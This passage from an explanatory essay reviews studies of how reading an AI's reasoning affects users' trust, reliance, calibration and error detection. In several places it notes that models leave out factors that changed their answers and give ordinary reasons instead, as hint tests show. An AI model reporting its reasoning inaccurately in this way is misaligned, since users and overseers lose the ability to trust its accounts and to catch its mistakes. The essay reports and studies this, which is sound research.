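Even so, the reasoning is an incomplete record of what an assistant knows about someone, because models often leave out factors that affected their answers. A page listing the user's saved memories and the files consulted for each answer would be more complete and easier to read. It would not include guesses the model made along the way, so the case for showing users the reasoning is strongest for inferred facts. A developer could keep the reasoning closed by default and let the account holder open it, which would limit what onlookers see. But people trying to copy the model can have accounts too, so a developer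 worried about distillation may prefer to offer only the list.

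## What reading the reasoning does to users' trust and judgement

Supporters of visible reasoning say it lets users check a model's answers. Researchers have tested this by showing people an AI's answers with and without reasoning. Their experiments measure two things that are easy to confuse. One is how much people trust the AI, based on their ratings or how often they follow its advice. The other is whether that trust is well placed, meaning that people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

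Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these mistakes, lists them separately from agreement with the AI. The distinction matters because agreement can rise when people accept more right answers or when they accept more wrong ones.

### How more trust can mean fewer good decisions

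Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who can't look up the answers has to accept or reject each one.

| | Answers only | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 74 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 14 | 4 |
| All answers accepted | 76 | 90 |
| Good decisions | 84 | 78 |

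When the reasoning is visible, the user accepts 14 more answers and would probably report more trust in the model. But only four of them are right, so the number of good decisions falls from 84 to 78. The user would now do better by accepting every answer, which would give 80 good decisions.

Reasoning that makes users accept more of a model's answers can still improve their decisions overall, as long as they accept more extra right answers than extra wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If seeing the reasoning raises a user's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for both, the user accepts eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, a net gain of six good decisions. In this example, the reasoning does harm only if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers more than four times as much as the rate for right ones.

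*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people gained from agreeing more often with an AI that was right 75% of the time. When they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input, their share of good decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but they barely improved at telling right advice from wrong. The gain was close to what they would have got by agreeing with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Such a gain disappears if the AI is right only half the time, and it may not be worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good.

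### Readers who know something the model doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had an education score and an experience score. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, made their own choice about each new candidate, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and chose again. They earned money for every correct choice.

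After 20 candidates, participants also began to see a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other two scores in the formula for the correct choice. The researchers told them that the AI couldn't see this score.

One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking". The second group read brief reasoning, with one line of argument leading to the recommendation, and the third read extensive reasoning, with three lines of argument. Both texts were streamlined versions of Gemini's original reasoning.

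| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final choices that agreed with the AI, without the extra score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final choices that agreed with the AI, with the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning made people rely less on their own knowledge. The agreement figures support this well, because participants followed the AI more when its reasoning was shown, even though they knew it lacked the most useful score. Three lines of argument were no more persuasive than one.

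The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Before the extra score appeared, the AI was more accurate than the participants, and those who read its reasoning did slightly better because they followed the AI more, so they had less to gain afterwards. Their smaller gain doesn't show that their final decisions were worse than those of people who saw no reasoning.

### Readers who can't solve the problem

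*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people with much less knowledge of their own to draw on. The participants were high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. Each saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek's R1, four of which were correct. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

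| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

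In the paper's results, people who read the raw reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. Of the answers they accepted, 41.9% were wrong, compared with 47.3% in the group that saw no explanation. These figures for raw reasoning don't support the abstract's claim that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

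The abstract's conclusion fits the one-sided arguments better, since they made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier large experiment in which explanations alone also made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People there relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

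Palod and colleagues recommend giving users arguments on both sides, which produced the least overreliance. But each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

When participants said they knew the answer to a problem, they judged correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 63.6% with the raw reasoning. When they said they couldn't solve it, they judged correctly 46.7% of the time with no explanation and 58.9% with the raw reasoning. These subgroups are small, but the pattern would help reconcile this experiment with the hiring study. Reading the reasoning may help people who have little other information and distract people who already know the answer.

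Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the raw reasoning helpful. They found it helpful in 56.5% of cases, and in those cases they accepted 86.7% of answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants were also more likely to say that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written those arguments afterwards.

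### Overestimating one's own performance

Seeing a model's reasoning can also affect how well people think they themselves have done. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which 559 people solved ten logic problems in the style of the US law school entrance test with an AI's help. They had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could ask it as many further questions as they liked. The AI answered five of the ten problems correctly.

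| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Summaries raised trust without improving or harming the results. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because the answer-only and summary groups both used GPT-5.

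The group that read the full reasoning did worst, but that reasoning came from gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, because GPT-5's raw reasoning isn't public. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored the same, but the models could still answer participants' follow-up questions differently. This group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, while the others saw it automatically. The lower score might therefore come from the length of the reasoning, the model that wrote it or the button.

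After each problem, participants rated their confidence that they had solved it. Fernandes and colleagues scored these ratings with a standard formula:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The score is the squared difference between a person's confidence in their answer, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The averages were 0.289 for the answer-only group, 0.296 for the summary group and 0.342 for the full reasoning group. Rating every answer at 50% would have scored 0.25, so people in all three groups would, on average, have scored better by doing that.

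Participants' comments suggest one reason. In the full reasoning group, 35.3% described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. One wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Others felt the text had guided them through the problem, which may have made them feel they understood it. About a tenth found the full reasoning a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten it.

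People who enjoyed the interaction more also overestimated their scores more. Trust no longer predicted the overestimate once the researchers controlled for enjoyment. This fits the idea that people mistake a smooth, interesting exchange for understanding, but the finding is only a correlation. People who said they carefully planned and checked their own thinking when working with AI also overestimated slightly more, so asking users whether they read critically is unlikely to identify the ones who do.

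### Confident wording

How certain the reasoning sounds also affects readers. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check six facts with an AI. Each person saw reasoning with and without a mistake, and with a confident closing sentence, a doubtful one or none. The researchers varied the closing sentences independently of whether the reasoning was sound, so they were no guide to its accuracy.

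People accepted the AI's answer 96% of the time after a confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% after a doubtful one. They also trusted the AI most after a confident sentence and least after a doubtful one. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button made no significant difference, though with about 23 people per group the study could have missed a modest effect.

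Mistakes in the reasoning lowered acceptance of the AI's answers from 94% to 86%. In the study's example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning first puts Miami in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would be rejecting a correct answer. If the other questions worked the same way, the fall in acceptance was underreliance rather than good judgement. The study also had no group without reasoning, so it can't show whether displaying the reasoning was better than leaving it out.

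Confident wording can make readers less critical even when they don't report more trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues gave each of 800 people one picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They also showed the AI's reasoning, edited to sound hedged ("might"), neutral or confident ("definitely"). People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts and 40.5% of the confident ones, but trusted the AI about equally. Some texts contained no error, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms.

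Sun and colleagues found an effect on trust and Park and colleagues didn't, probably because they tested it differently. Sun's study expressed the AI's confidence in a separate sentence, which is more noticeable than the few changed words in Park's. Sun's participants also saw confident and doubtful versions one after another and could compare them, whereas Park's saw only one text each.

### Missing steps

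Park and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake. Readers noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions, where the researchers had removed a step that the argument needed. Readers also reported an error in 15.5% of the texts that had none. Omissions were also the hardest mistakes to detect for six AI models given the same task.

People who missed a mistake trusted the AI almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.23). People who noticed a mistake rated their trust at 1.99. Readers lower their trust when they find a mistake, so the main problem is that they miss mistakes.

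Omissions can be even harder to notice in real use. The participants in this experiment had a gap in the argument to find. If a model leaves out a factor that changed its answer, as in the hint tests, and gives an ordinary reason instead, the written argument may have no gap.

### "Thinking" that does no work

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before replying, the chatbot showed some of them a statement of its intentions for five seconds, promising either empathy or expert guidance. The statement played no part in producing the advice, which the software generated with the same instructions in every group.

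People who saw the empathetic statement rated the chatbot warmer than people who saw no statement (4.71 out of 7, versus 4.01). Those who saw the expert statement rated it higher for understanding and trust (71.6 out of 100, versus 61.7). Neither statement significantly changed how competent people thought the chatbot was or whether they wanted to use it again.

The pause itself may explain some of this. The group without a statement got its advice sooner, and several people in the other groups liked that the chatbot seemed to take time to think carefully. But some people found the empathetic statement fake or patronising, and one was disappointed because it had led them to expect a more personal reply than the advice that followed.

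The experiment shows that a few words presented as thinking can improve people's impression of a chatbot even when the way it produces its advice hasn't changed. A rise in trust after a company adds a reasoning display is therefore poor evidence that users have learned anything about the answers. The experiment didn't test whether anyone followed bad advice.

### Whether readers can tell which step mattered

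To find where a model went wrong, a reader may need to know which sentences in its reasoning influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether 80 university graduates could identify these influences in the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for simple mathematics problems.

The researchers removed one sentence at a time from the model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as a cause. Participants then saw the reasoning up to that later sentence and chose its cause from four earlier sentences. They also saw how the later sentence would have begun without the cause.

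Participants were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody reached 50%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Even on questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

One test question shows why the task is so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. Partway through, it writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the earlier sentence that led the model to write this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model moved on to planning what to find first. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gives the distance.

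The distance was also in the question, so the model could still read it after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. The test therefore identifies what made the model write a particular sentence next, which isn't always where it got its information. A reader who picked the sentence with the distance was wrong about what led the model to write the next sentence, but might still have understood the arithmetic. The result is good evidence against reading the text as a record of what caused each step, but much weaker evidence that people can't follow the calculation or find a wrong number in it.

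Participants scored 37.8% on R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, so how easily people can trace causes may depend a lot on the model.

### Displays that help people find mistakes

Several research teams have tried to make reasoning easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) divided 125 people into four groups and asked them to look for mistakes in solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read plain text. The other three saw a summary of the problem and the same steps with coloured values, presented as highlighted text, lines of code or a diagram, depending on the group. Most could also move through the solution one step at a time.

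People who used the diagram detected 85.6% of errors and took 57.9 seconds per question, compared with 73.5% and 64.7 seconds for those who read plain text. Results for the code and highlighted text fell in between. However, nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained a mistake, so someone who suspected every solution would do well. The test therefore gives little information about false alarms, which would be a bigger problem for users of a model that is usually right.

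Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did measure false alarms. They showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats:

- the answer with almost no working
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- the most common result from several attempts
- a plan followed by its execution
- a list of smaller problems solved in order
- a general template applied to the problem

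More people preferred the plan (26%) than any other format, but participants located only 57.1% of the mistakes in it, compared with 95.5% in the plain steps and 90.5% in the list of smaller problems. False alarms were lowest for the plain steps, at 7.7%, and highest for the list, at 20.8%. Each person judged only one problem in each format, so these rates probably represent two and five false alarms. The differences in locating mistakes are large enough to take more seriously.

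Structure helped in Zhou's experiment but often didn't in Lim's. Zhou and colleagues changed only how people viewed the steps, whereas Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve the problem differently for each format, so the wording, length and detail changed too. A developer could get the benefit Zhou found by using software to rearrange the finished text, without altering how its model reasons. But a diagram of a long raw chain of thought would have to leave out a great deal, and a model would probably have to choose what to keep, which is the same problem summaries have.

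Showing reasoning as a diagram doesn't always help people understand it. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students saw the combined reasoning of four models as a diagram, as separate attempts with a vote count, or as a debate. They understood it about equally well in each form, scoring 82%, 82% and 79% respectively. A study this small could easily miss a real difference.

Warnings have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately, which suggests people also became less willing to accept correct answers.

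Fernandes and colleagues propose that an interface should ask users for their own reasoning before it shows the model's. Some of their participants already worked this way, using the AI to challenge answers they had reached themselves. But the hiring managers in Chen's experiment had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, and its reasoning still made them agree with it more. Making people commit to an answer first may not prevent this unless they also have to explain their answer.

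### How far the results carry over

Only three of these experiments (Levy et al., Palod et al. and Fernandes et al.) showed people raw reasoning, all of it from open-weight models released in 2025. The solutions averaged about four steps in Lim's experiment and ranged from four to seven in Zhou's. A current model can write thousands of words on a hard task, and someone who reliably finds the mistake in a four-step solution may not read that much.

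The experiments also made people pay attention to the reasoning in ways that products don't. Chen's participants watched it appear word by word, and Park's had to say whether it contained an error. Many products hide the reasoning until the user opens it. Users who open it are probably more curious or suspicious than average, and they may read it more critically than participants who had no choice. The text wouldn't affect most other users, because they never see it.

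The AI was also wrong unusually often in Palod's and Fernandes's experiments, failing on half the problems in each. If a model is nearly always right, agreeing with it more often would usually improve people's decisions, but they would also have less practice at spotting mistakes and less reason to look for them.

The biggest gap is that none of these experiments tested programmers who read reasoning to fix their own prompts and agents. That was the main use described by the people who complained when Google withdrew visible reasoning. These programmers know what they asked for, can run the code, and can try again with different instructions.

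Some of the results still suggest how a programmer might do in the earlier login bug example, where the agent wrongly assumed that sessions lasted 24 hours. A programmer who knows the real limit could recognise the mistake without working out which sentence caused which. That is closer to spotting an invented detail, which Park's readers did about two thirds of the time, than to Levy's test. If the agent had never mentioned the session limit, the programmer would have had to notice an omission, which most of Park's readers failed to do.

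A direct test would give programmers failed runs from their own projects, with the raw reasoning, a summary of it, or only the action log. It would measure how long they took to find the cause and how often they settled on the wrong one.
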